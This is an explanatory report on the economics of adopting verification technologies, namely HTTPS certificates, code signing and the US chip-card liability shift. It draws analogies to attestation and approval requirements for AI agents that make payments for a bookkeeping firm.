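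Most of these costs were the same for small and large sites. A $178 certificate cost nearly 2 cents per visit for a site with 10,000 visits a year, but a negligible amount per visit for a site with a billion.

Large sites worried more about the computing load. Google reported in 2010 that encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on Gmail's front-end servers and added less than 2% to network traffic. But Techdirt's *Netflix Moving To Encrypted Streams* (2015) quotes Netflix as saying its servers had lost up to 50% of their capacity. A video server does little except move data, so encryption probably takes a much larger share of its work. In October 2014, the Netflix engineer Watson (2014) called it unreasonable to expect a standard alone to succeed against such costs. Six months later, after its engineers had improved the software, Netflix decided that its users' privacy justified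 the cost, which was still significant.

Encryption also made pages slower to load, because the browser and server had to exchange extra messages before sending any content. In *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014) loaded each of the 500 most popular sites 20 times with encryption and 20 times without. On a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second on about 90% of sites and at least 1.2 seconds on a quarter of them. On fibre, it added more than half a second on 40% of sites. Engineers have since removed most of this delay, and by 2019 Aas and colleagues considered the overhead negligible for typical uses.

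Some of the cost of HTTPS fell on companies that had no say in the decision to encrypt. Internet providers keep copies of popular files to avoid fetching them again, but they can't do this with encrypted traffic. Naylor and colleagues calculated that one mobile operator's system, serving 3 million people, would have to fetch an extra 2 terabytes a day, or only about 0.7 megabytes per person. Parental filters that block individual web pages would also stop working.

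Advertising held back some sites that were willing to pay for encryption. Scott Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* explains that a browser may warn about or block unencrypted material on an encrypted page, so a site that relied on adverts had to wait for its advertising suppliers to switch too. A bank would accept all these costs because it stood to lose money if someone intercepted a password, but a blog had much less reason to, even though its readers might be spied on.

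### How the default changed

The largest services were the first to switch to HTTPS by default, Gmail in January 2010 and Facebook in April 2013. Two months after Facebook's switch, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Naylor and colleagues followed the traffic of about 25,000 homes with a European internet provider and found that the encrypted share of web connections more than doubled in two years, to 44.3% in September 2014. Snowden's disclosures can't explain all of that rise, because the sharpest jump came with Facebook's earlier switch.

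In August 2014 Google began favouring encrypted sites in its search rankings, but described this as "a very lightweight signal". HTTPS still accounted for only 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

Browser makers then began to reserve useful features for encrypted sites. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced a plan to do this in April 2015. A year later Chrome stopped giving unencrypted sites a visitor's location. Both browsers also required HTTPS for service workers, which let a site keep working offline. These restrictions gave site owners a commercial reason to encrypt, even if they cared little about visitors' privacy.

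Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority run by ISRG, opened to the public in December 2015 and offered certificates for free. Around that time, 39% of page loads used encryption, according to ISRG (2019). Let's Encrypt also automated the process of getting a certificate. Software on the web server requests one, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random token. The software posts the token at a set address on the site, where Let's Encrypt fetches it. Only someone who controls the site could have put the token there, so Let's Encrypt can issue the certificate without involving a person. The certificate lasts 90 days, which encourages site owners to automate renewal too.

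A new CA is useless until browsers trust it, and an addition to the list of trusted CAs can take years to reach most phones. Let's Encrypt's founders considered buying an established CA's root key for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, a CA that browsers already trusted, agreed to vouch for their certificates.

The first money came from Akamai and Cisco, which sell internet infrastructure, and from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 2018 the organisation spent about $3 million, not counting donated services. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its funding, grants and large gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. By January 2019 its certificates covered 155 million domain names, so each name cost about 2 cents a year.

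Free certificates mattered most to hosting companies, which run websites for other people. Many had charged extra for HTTPS. Now a host could write one program that encrypted every customer's site without the customers doing anything. About 200 hosts built this into their services. The largest network, Unified Layer, had nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, 27% of all the publicly reachable names that Let's Encrypt covered.

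In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. At the time, 63% of US page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018, and by 2019 the HTTPS share was 72 to 95%, depending on the platform. It reached 95 to 99% around 2020 and then stopped rising. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic went to home routers and office networks, which can't easily get certificates. Excluding these private sites, the HTTPS share in October 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

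To push the remaining sites harder to adopt HTTPS, Google announced in October 2025 that Chrome would ask users' permission before opening any public site without it. A year later, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that this setting was now on by default for all users. They explain that people overlook the "Not secure" label, and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that nearly 95% of desktop users don't see the prompt in a given week.

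In 2015, the prompt would have appeared for more than half of all page loads, and people would have learned to click through it or changed browsers. Google could penalise the last few per cent of sites only because cheaper encryption and milder pressure had already moved the rest to HTTPS.

### How much each step contributed

Felt and colleagues think popular sites moved to HTTPS because of public demand and because they wanted the features that browsers reserved for it. For smaller sites, they credit Let's Encrypt and hosting companies. These are informed opinions, not experimental results, from employees of Google, Mozilla and Cisco, all of which promoted or funded HTTPS.

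Data from Aas and colleagues, who founded Let's Encrypt or worked on it, allow a rough check. They followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
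| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of unencrypted sites fell by about 41,800, and the number using Let's Encrypt rose by about 30,200. But Aas and colleagues report that three quarters of the long-standing popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously used another CA. If that proportion holds here, Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS to only about 7,600 of these sites. This estimate is rough because the paper gives two very different counts of popular sites that use Let's Encrypt.

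Let's Encrypt did much more for small sites. In January 2019 it supplied the certificates for 58% of all domain names that answered over HTTPS. But only 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox used its certificates, because people spend most of their time on a few large sites that buy certificates elsewhere. So although Let's Encrypt explains much of the rise in encrypted sites, most of the rise in encrypted page loads came from the large ones.

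The effect of the "Not secure" label is harder to judge. The number of unencrypted sites in the table fell by 38% in the 11 months to January 2018, but by only 32% in the following year, when the label arrived. But Google had announced its plans in September 2016, so site owners may have acted early to avoid the label. The warnings about passwords also began in early 2017, just before the decline accelerated.

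These steps do not explain why some countries lagged. In February 2017 Chrome users on Windows spent 76% of their browsing time on encrypted pages in the United States, but 52% in Japan and 44% in South Korea. Sites in all three countries dealt with the same browsers and could use the same free certificates. Felt and colleagues could not say whether the reasons were cultural, technical or legal.

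No figures separate the ranking signal's effect from everything else that happened after 2014. Government orders played a limited part, because the White House required HTTPS on US federal websites but not on private ones.

### Why certificate authorities had little reason to be careful

HTTPS became common before the certificate authorities (CAs) behind it became reliable. A browser trusts hundreds of CAs, and in the original design any of them could issue a certificate for any domain. A bank could not protect itself against false certificates by paying the most careful CA, because an attacker could get one for the bank's domain from a careless CA.

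*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, a 2013 study by Asghari and colleagues, found that a few firms dominated the certificate market and that prices for similar products varied widely. It found no race to the bottom in which sellers cut prices until nobody spent anything on security. Aas and colleagues found that even with competition from a free rival, the five largest certificate authorities charged at least as much for a basic certificate in 2019 as in 2015.

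High prices did not make the CAs careful. Schneier on Security's *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption* (2014) quotes a later paper that lists the reasons. CAs hid security incidents, and their customers and the public bore the losses. Browser makers also couldn't stop trusting a major CA, because too many sites would have stopped working. Large CAs may therefore have been a safer purchase for websites, regardless of how well those CAs protected their keys.

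Browser makers eventually used their position to make CAs behave better, by tightening their requirements and promoting Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record new certificates so that domain owners can spot false ones. They can also force changes quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives CAs and websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on a CA key of one common type. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning on affected sites. Google is making the change to speed up the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, but CAs and websites have to do most of the work.

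### Two safeguards that did not catch on

Extended-validation (EV) certificates were meant to show which company ran a site. A certificate authority (CA) spent days or weeks checking the company's documents and charged more than for an ordinary certificate. In return, browsers displayed the company's legal name beside the web address.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether visitors used this information. For two weeks, Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of installations in each group. If people had relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have left sites sooner, or submitted fewer forms and card details. Most measures of behaviour did not change. The clearest difference was that people who saw the name were more likely to click on it.

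The experiment simulated a perfect copy of a genuine site that lacked only the EV certificate, so it could not test whether a missing company name would help someone notice a less convincing fake. But the name could also confuse people who did look. Visitors to the personal finance site Mint saw the name of its owner, Intuit, and other researchers had obtained EV certificates with misleading company names.

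Chrome and Firefox announced in August 2019 that they would remove the display, according to Troy Hunt's *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*. Callan (2019), who worked for the certificate seller Sectigo, argued for a better display instead in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*.

Companies kept buying a signal that visitors ignored. Aas and colleagues found that over 83% of the 100 most popular sites used EV or a similar certificate with a lighter company check. A "verified agent" badge on a bookkeeping firm's website could fail in the same way. Thompson and colleagues recommend full-page warnings over reassuring badges because people can't overlook the warnings. Software can go further and make the decision itself, as sol pbc's journal app does.

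The other disappointment was DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into a network address. With an extension called DANE, a site could publish its own key in the directory without needing a CA. Engineers signed the top level of the directory in 2010 and published DANE in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened. But in 2019, Aas and colleagues found almost no web servers using DANE and no major browser that supported it.

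A domain's owner has to sign its records, look after the keys and renew the signatures before they expire. Only visitors whose software checks the signatures gain protection, and they can't reach the site if a signature expires. If they make up 5% of all visitors, the owner does all this work for a twentieth of the possible benefit. The owner still needs an ordinary certificate for everyone else, so DANE saves no money. Browser makers have little reason to support keys that hardly any site publishes.

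Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because its certificates worked in existing browsers from the first day. Aas and colleagues suggest that designers of new identity systems should attach their evidence to ordinary certificates, so that old software keeps working while new software also checks the evidence. A bookkeeping firm could likewise attach an attestation to an ordinary payment instruction. A bank whose software didn't support the attestation could ignore it and still make the payment.

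### How far the comparison with AI goes

The cost of verifying AI is falling, much as the cost of HTTPS did. The bookkeeping firm might eventually get attestation when its host turns it on, which is how millions of small sites got certificates. A free public Verifier might cost its sponsors little, because a computer can check an attestation automatically, just as Let's Encrypt checks a token.

No company in AI has the position that browser makers have, though a few, such as the chip makers and the largest cloud providers, are powerful enough to set conditions too. Nearly every visitor reaches a website through a browser, so a site that Chrome warns about will lose visitors whoever owns it. An AI agent, by contrast, might reach a bank through a programming interface, a supplier by email and a tax office through a web form, and each recipient decides what evidence to require. If one bank refused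 payments from unverified agents, the bookkeeping firm could move its account to another. Operating system makers have more control over the programs people install, and have used it to require signatures. Card networks can move fraud losses between banks and shops.

Even a bank with that much power would have a timing problem. While few agents carry attestations, a warning about every unverified payment would appear so often that staff would learn to dismiss it, as web users would have if browsers had warned about every unencrypted page in 2015.

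Evidence of an agent's conduct is also harder to standardise. Let's Encrypt uses a random token to check the same thing for every site, that the applicant controls the domain. Whether an agent's payment was proper depends on the client's limits, approvers and suppliers. Checking that is closer to extended validation, where people had to examine each company's documents and the result could still mislead. An attestation of which code ran could become a default, as ordinary certificates did, but proof that an agent followed each client's rules would be much harder to make routine.

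## Code signing: when distributors require proof of origin

When someone installs the bookkeeping firm's agent, the computer may check who made it. This check relies on code signing, in which a software publisher adds a digital signature to a program so that the user's system can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Companies that run operating systems, app stores and software registries can require signatures because many developers have no other way to reach their users.

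### How a signature ties a program to its publisher

To sign a program on Windows, a publisher first generates a private key and a matching public key (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, *Certified Malware*, 2017). A certificate authority (CA) checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that links its name to the public key. The publisher then computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with the private key. When someone installs the program, their computer recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate traces back to a CA it trusts.

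People may use a program for years after its publisher's signing certificate expires. To keep the signature valid, the publisher can get a timestamp from a separate authority, showing that the program was signed while the certificate was current. But timestamps make a stolen key harder to deal with, because the certificate authority (CA) has to choose a date from which to revoke the certificate, and programs with earlier timestamps stay valid. If the date is too late, some malware keeps a valid signature. Revoking from the day the certificate was issued avoids this but also invalidates the publisher's legitimate programs.

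### Who pays and who checks

Windows relies mainly on warnings. When someone downloads an unsigned program, a filter called SmartScreen shows "Windows protected your PC", and the user must choose "Run anyway" to continue. According to Microsoft, a new signed program can also trigger a warning, but that warning includes the publisher's name. It says later versions of a signed program can inherit the reputation of earlier ones. An unsigned program has to build its reputation again with every update. Windows 11 also has a stricter feature, Smart App Control, which blocks unsigned programs that lack a good reputation.

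Developers pay to reduce these warnings. Microsoft charges about $10 a month for its own signing service and says certificates from independent CAs cost $150 to $300 a year. Extended-validation (EV) certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, cost $400 or more. The CA Sectigo lists higher prices for ordinary certificates, starting at $536.25 a year on a five-year plan. Microsoft signs apps in the Microsoft Store for free if they use its MSIX package format.

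For a commercial developer, avoiding the warning can justify the fee. Suppose 1,000 people want to buy a $30 program and a tenth of them give up when they see the warning. The developer loses $3,000 in sales, while a year of Microsoft's signing service costs $120. The author of a free program would lose the same number of users but no money, so they have less reason to pay.

Since June 2023, publishers have also had to keep their private keys in secure hardware, such as a USB token. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) sets this rule for CAs. The SSL Store's *Code Signing Price Changes as CAs Align With New Industry Standards* (2023) says the rule was meant to stop criminals from signing malware with stolen keys. It also reports that Sectigo raised the list price of a one-year certificate from $179 to $379, then added $50 for a token and $40 to $90 for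 shipping. This raised a new customer's bill from $179 to between $469 and $519. DigiCert kept its price at $539 but charged $120 for a token, and the Greek CA HARICA didn't raise its prices. The hardware alone doesn't explain Sectigo's increase, so Sectigo may have used the rule to charge more.

Apple checks the program as well as the publisher. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains that developers who distribute Mac apps outside the App Store need a certificate from Apple and must submit each app for notarization, in which Apple scans it for known malware. Without both, the app won't run under the Mac's default settings. According to Apple's *Notarization*, if Apple later finds that an app is malicious, it can block the app by sending Macs a record containing the app's hash. Developers pay $99 a year for a membership that covers the certificate and the scans.

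Open-source developers usually pay nothing to prove where their code came from. They share code through registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Both offer trusted publishing, in which the developer tells the registry which automated workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs on a service such as GitHub, the service issues a short-lived credential that identifies the workflow, so the developer doesn't have to store a long-lived password that someone could steal.

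Sigstore, a free signing system, can use the same identity to sign a build attestation, a record of the source repository and workflow that produced the package. Unlike a TEE's attestation, it doesn't show what a machine is running. The signing keys are short-lived, so developers don't have to manage them.

Other people cover the costs. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs npm. PyPI depends on sponsors, including the network company Fastly, which donates infrastructure (PyPI, 2025). PyPI has only one full-time employee working on safety, who handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 with help from volunteers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

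| | Windows | Mac apps outside the App Store | npm and PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's annual fee | About $120 to over $500; free for some Store apps | $99 | None |
| Who identifies the publisher | A CA or Microsoft | Apple | A build service such as GitHub |
| Without a signature or build attestation | Usually a warning, which the user can override | The app won't run under default settings | The package normally installs as usual |

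### When checking is left to the user

PyPI's earlier experience with signatures shows how checking can fail when it is left to users. For years, developers could upload PGP signatures, but users had to find the signer's public key and decide whether to trust it. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that developers uploaded about 50,000 signatures over three years, using 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public directories, and others had expired or lacked a valid link to an identity, so only 36% allowed any meaningful check. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered just 0.3% of the files uploaded. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023.

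Stufft counted signatures and keys, so his figures don't show how many people checked them. Anyone who tried would have failed with nearly two thirds of the keys. In the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one developer said people had avoided signing partly because administrators had hinted for years that they would remove it. That may explain some of the low use, but developers also had little reason to sign, because PyPI's installer accepted unsigned packages just as easily.

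A Mac automatically checks an app's signature when someone first opens it after downloading. Apple doesn't have to persuade users to learn about keys, and a developer who refuses to sign loses most users. A distributor can therefore make sellers pay for evidence even when buyers would never ask for it.

Build attestations take less effort to produce than PGP signatures, because PyPI's standard publishing workflow adds them automatically, but users still have to choose to check them. On npm, users have to run a separate command to do so, as Adventures in Nodeland explains. Python users can record attestation details in a lock file, which lists the exact package versions a project uses. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that a lock file with these details would have alerted users when an attacker uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI.

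Attestations can be useful even if nobody checks them before installing a package. After an attack on the Python project Ultralytics, investigators used its attestations to work out what had happened, according to Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

Adoption is far from universal. According to Sigstore, just over 5% of PyPI's 360 most popular projects published build attestations when PyPI introduced them in November 2024. By 2026, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, but most evidently did not, since PyPI gained 130,000 projects in 2025 alone.

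Estimates for npm disagree. In April 2026, only six of its 50 most-downloaded packages had build attestations. A month later, Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* implied that about half of the top packages used it. Commit looks for the same attestations, so the two counts must cover different sets of packages. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, describes trusted publishing and records of origin as becoming "table stakes" for every major registry, which fits what registries offer better than what developers use.

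### Malware with valid signatures

A compulsory check can fail if the evidence behind it is unreliable. Kim and colleagues selected a small group of files for close study from antivirus reports on about a million signed malicious files. Of these 325 samples, 189 carried valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. Kim and colleagues found 72 certificates whose keys criminals had probably stolen and 27 that CAs had issued to impostors. The researchers also copied signatures from legitimate files onto known malware. The copied signatures were invalid, but 34 antivirus products then failed to detect some of the malware, apparently because they didn't check the signatures properly.

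Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, studied 1.33 million samples of signed Windows malware. About 82% had invalid signatures, which typically produce an "Unknown developer" warning, so the check hinders most of these attackers. But about 228,000 samples used certificates from CAs that Windows trusts, and more than 91,000 could still pass Microsoft's signature check when Zhao and colleagues wrote the paper. CAs had revoked only 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates involved.

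Among the ten largest CAs, Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between a certificate's price and the number of abused certificates, though a weak one would be hard to detect with only ten companies. Microsoft's certificates appeared on much less malware than its share of harmless software would suggest. Zhao and colleagues think Microsoft may be unusually good at preventing abuse, and it has more to lose than an independent CA if malware spreads on Windows. Another possible explanation is that much of the harmless software may be Microsoft's own.

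The 2023 hardware rule makes keys harder to steal, but an attacker may not need to steal them. Kim and colleagues studied malware that infects developers' computers and inserts itself into programs before the developers sign them. Keeping the key on a USB token would not prevent this, because the developer would still use it to sign the infected program. From 180 developers' machines, variants of this malware could reach 93,016 other machines.

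### The attack on TanStack

Attackers used a similar method against npm in 2026. On 11 May, a worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. AppSecSanta (2026) reports that the publishing took six minutes and that an outside researcher noticed within twenty minutes. One of TanStack's packages has 16.8 million downloads a week.

TanStack already used trusted publishing. The attacker broke into the automated workflow and took its short-lived credential from the build machine's memory, according to Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* (2026). The malicious packages therefore carried valid build attestations, which correctly listed TanStack's workflow as their source. Three weeks later, an attacker used a stolen GitHub account to publish malware in 32 of Red Hat's packages, again with valid attestations.

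These attacks came just after GitHub, which owns npm, had begun to push trusted publishing. GitHub had originally meant to let adoption grow gradually. But after a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in 2025 using compromised accounts, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) urged developers to switch as soon as possible. Trusted publishing protects against stolen passwords, but TanStack and Red Hat lost control of the workflow itself.

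Eleven days after the TanStack attack, GitHub released a further safeguard called staged publishing. *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a developer can restrict a workflow so that it only places new versions in a queue, where a person must approve each one, preferably on a separate, trusted device. By September, npm had to scan each queued version for malware before anyone could approve it, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). These checks bring npm closer to Apple's system, but GitHub recommends the queue without requiring it. Staged publishing also takes more of the developer's time, because a person must approve releases that used to be fully automatic.

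A bookkeeping firm could face the same problem if an attacker took over its payment agent. Requiring separate approval for large payments would help for the same reason separate approval helps npm, provided the attacker couldn't also control the approver's device.

### The burden on small developers

Mandatory signing costs small developers more per user. Apple's $99 fee is about a cent per user for an app with 10,000 users, but almost $5 for one with 20. Nonprofits, accredited schools and government bodies can apply for a waiver, but individuals and one-person businesses can't, as Copes points out in *Should you pay for the Apple Developer Program?* The cost also depends on where a developer lives. Microsoft offers its $10-a-month service to individuals only in the United States and Canada. A lone developer in Germany distributing outside the Microsoft Store has to buy a more expensive certificate,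 unless the project is open source and qualifies for free signing from the SignPath Foundation.

Reputation can be a bigger obstacle than the fee. Microsoft says SmartScreen can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs to stop showing warnings. A program that needs 300 installs and gets 20 a week takes 15 weeks, while a popular program might get there in an hour. The small German software company it audiotranskription (2026) complained on Microsoft's support forum in April 2026 that its installer had triggered warnings for more than four months. The company had a valid certificate, but had recently renewed it with a new key. CAs can no longer issue certificates that last more than 460 days, so small publishers may have this problem more often.

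Developers also depend on decisions they can't control. EV certificates used to be worth paying extra for because they immediately gave new programs a good reputation in SmartScreen, but Microsoft removed that advantage in 2024. Duquette (2026) reports in *Azure Artifact Signing identity suspended after trial-to-PAYG transition* that Microsoft suspended her signing identity soon after she moved from a free trial to a paid account, and that its website gave her no way to fix the problem. Her post gives only one side of the dispute. A Windows developer in her position could buy a certificate from a CA instead, but Mac developers have no alternative because only Apple issues the certificates they need.

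Free signing still takes work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, objected that developers had to set up trusted publishing separately for each package, although some maintain hundreds. It judged the system not yet ready for critical projects. GitHub has since added tools for configuring many packages at once. Trusted publishing also gives more influence to the services that run the workflows, especially GitHub, because it runs npm and hosts many of the workflows that publish to it.

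A distributor could fairly easily address the complaint about cost by waiving the fee for small developers and recovering the money from large ones. Limiting the distributor's power is harder. Windows does this partly by letting users override most warnings, which keeps unsigned software available but also lets people run malware. A stricter system would need an appeals process, and a small developer might go out of business while waiting for a decision.

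### Who could require evidence from agents

Several kinds of company could set conditions for AI agents. An operating system could block unsigned agents from being installed, or an app store could reject them. A cloud marketplace could list only agents that run in a TEE, and could check their attestations for every customer. Agents also need connectors to reach email, accounting software or a bank, and many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. A registry of MCP connectors could require build attestations. RedMonk describes registries, including those for MCP, as taking over decisions about trust that developers used to make themselves.

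Existing rules cover some agents as ordinary software. For example, if the bookkeeping firm downloads an agent as a Mac app from a supplier's website, Apple's signing and scanning rules apply. PyPI and npm encourage build attestations for the packages an agent uses, but don't require them. Some agent stores and cloud marketplaces may have stricter rules.

Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps by default, with exceptions that users could allow. It also said that it would expect AI agents to be more transparent about their behaviour. The first version, which it released for testing in November, requires signed drivers (the programs that control hardware) but not signed apps or agents. Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

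That release could still be useful to a bank. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) explains that Windows will combine eight security checks into a single yes-or-no result, backed by an attestation from the computer's security chip. A bank could ask for this attestation before accepting instructions from the bookkeeping firm's computer. The firm would not have to build the feature because it would come with Windows. The attestation would show that the computer's protections were turned on, but not which agent was running.

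Distributors may have less reason to demand proof about payments than about malware. Malware on a Mac harms Apple's own customers, who may blame Apple. When a bookkeeping agent pays the wrong supplier, the loss may fall on a client who has never dealt with the store that sold the agent. A store that sells its own agents might also use strict rules to keep out competitors. A firm that writes its own agent and runs it on its own server doesn't need a store, although it still needs a bank to move the money.

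## Chip payment cards: moving fraud losses to the party without the technology

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard connect the banks that issue cards with the shops that accept them, and both sides have to follow the networks' rules. In October 2015 the American networks used those rules to encourage the use of chip cards. A shop without a chip reader now had to pay for some frauds that the customer's bank had previously covered, though the networks didn't require anyone to adopt the technology.

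A magnetic stripe provides the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data almost useless at a terminal that reads chips. The standard for these chips is EMV, short for Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

### One counterfeit purchase

Suppose a thief copies the stripe on a customer's card, makes a counterfeit and uses it to buy a $500 phone in a shop. The customer reports the purchase to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. If the network's rules make the merchant liable, the issuer starts a chargeback, and the merchant's payment processor takes the $500 back out of the merchant's account. Otherwise the issuer normally bears the loss. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* gives the result for each combination of card and terminal:

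| Customer's genuine card | Merchant's terminal | Who loses the $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |

Before October 2015 the issuer generally paid in all four cases. The new rule changed only one of them, but it gave both sides a reason to adopt chips. Issuers had been paying for counterfeits, but a chip did nothing at a terminal that could only read stripes. If merchants had bought terminals that read chips, the savings would have gone to the issuers. Under the new rule, an issuer that put chips on its cards could shift the loss to any merchant without a chip reader, and the merchant could shift it back by installing one.

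The liability shift was narrow. According to EMV Connection (2017), it covered counterfeit magnetic-stripe cards that carried data from a chip card and were swiped at a terminal that couldn't read chips. Merchants were generally already liable when a thief used a card number online. Liability for stolen cards depended on the network. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* that Visa left those losses with the issuer, while Mastercard, American Express and Discover moved them to whichever side had the weaker security.

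### What merchants spent

Merchants faced most of the cost of switching to chip cards. Fortune's *Retailers face $8.65 billion bill for new generation of credit cards* (2015) put the cost of 15 million terminals at about $6.75 billion and the cost of new cards at $1.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* cites prices of $100 to $600 for a terminal and $1 to $4 for a chip card, compared with 25 to 50 cents for a stripe card.

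PYMNTS's *NRF Says Retailers Are Stuck With EMV Burdens* gives another estimate of $35 billion for the retail industry. Installation and software may explain much of the difference. Pay Magazine's *EMV Rollout* reports that retailers who met the deadline spent an average of about $2,000 per terminal, including the cost of connecting it to their other systems. At that price, 15 million terminals would cost $30 billion.

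Whether a terminal was worth $2,000 depended on how much fraud the merchant faced. Hayashi and colleagues collected data from payment processors for the year after the shift. The last column of this table divides $2,000 by each group's loss rate.

| Type of merchant | Merchant's fraud loss per $10,000 of stripe sales | Share of in-person sales made by chip | Stripe sales needed to lose $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
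| Department, big-box and clothing stores | $25.43 | 32% | $0.8 million |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $12.56 | 46% | $1.6 million |
| Travel | $8.96 | 18% | $2.2 million |
| Restaurants and bars | $2.99 | 13% | $6.7 million |

A restaurant with $500,000 a year in card sales would have needed 13 years to recover the cost of one terminal. The two groups with the highest losses had adopted chips fastest, which suggests that merchants responded to the incentive. Some merchants decided to accept the fraud. A payments executive quoted in eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover* gave the example of a convenience store with an average sale of $6, which had little reason to fight chargebacks. Others didn't know about the rule, including six of the ten small Chicago retailers Reuters interviewed for the article in Fortune seven months before the deadline.

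### How long adoption took

In September 2015, 392,000 American merchant locations, roughly 8% of the total, accepted Visa chip cards. The share reached 39% around the end of 2016, according to PYMNTS, and 63% by March 2018, according to Visa (2018). By June 2019, nearly four years after the shift, Visa (2019) counted 3.7 million locations, or 80%.

Some merchants paid for the technology and still bore the losses. A new terminal could not process chip payments until it passed a certification test, and small and medium-sized merchants often had to wait. One New York supermarket chain spent about $700,000 to meet the deadline, but in March 2016 its systems remained uncertified and it was still paying for fraud. Visa later softened the rule. From July 2016 issuers couldn't charge back counterfeit purchases below $25, and from October they had to absorb any losses after the tenth fraudulent purchase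 on an account.

Fuel pumps had a later deadline, October 2017, because they were harder to upgrade. In December 2016 Visa postponed it to October 2020, as Krebs on Security (2016) reported. A chip reader could cost more than $10,000 per pump, and some owners had to break up concrete to replace old pumps. During the pandemic, Visa (2020) moved its deadline again, to 17 April 2021, and Mastercard set its own for 16 April.

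Fraudsters took advantage of the delay. Mastercard (2020) found that fuel pumps accounted for 17% of the in-person fraud losses that issuers reported to it in the United States. Hayashi and colleagues had earlier found that fuel stations' losses rose from $1.31 to about $5.29 per $10,000 of in-person sales in the first year after the shift, even though their pumps were exempt. Visa's exemption didn't cover the tills inside, which may explain part of the increase.

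### Less counterfeiting, more remote fraud

Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants who had upgraded and by 62% across all merchants. The figure for all merchants is more informative, because thieves can move from shops with chip readers to shops without them. Visa had promoted the change, but a survey of the card networks for the Federal Reserve also found an early fall in counterfeit fraud, from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016 (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*).

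Over the same year, all in-person card fraud fell by $0.77 billion, but remote fraud, mostly online, rose by $1.17 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of that increase came from growth in online shopping, but the fraud rate also rose, from $15.45 to $18.71 per $10,000 of remote sales. Fraud had also moved online in other countries after they adopted chips. 3-D Secure, a safeguard for online purchases, was available, but the merchant, the issuer and the customer all had to use it. In 2013 only about 3% of American merchants used a system based on it.

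The fall in counterfeiting later reversed on debit cards that use networks such as Visa and Mastercard. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that counterfeit fraud on these cards fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person sales in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person debit payments used a chip card at a chip terminal. Visa's figures stop in 2019 and include credit cards, so they don't directly contradict these findings. The rate was $8.00 in 2023, according to newer data from the Kansas City Fed. In France and Australia, the rate for all cards was about 10 cents in 2021.

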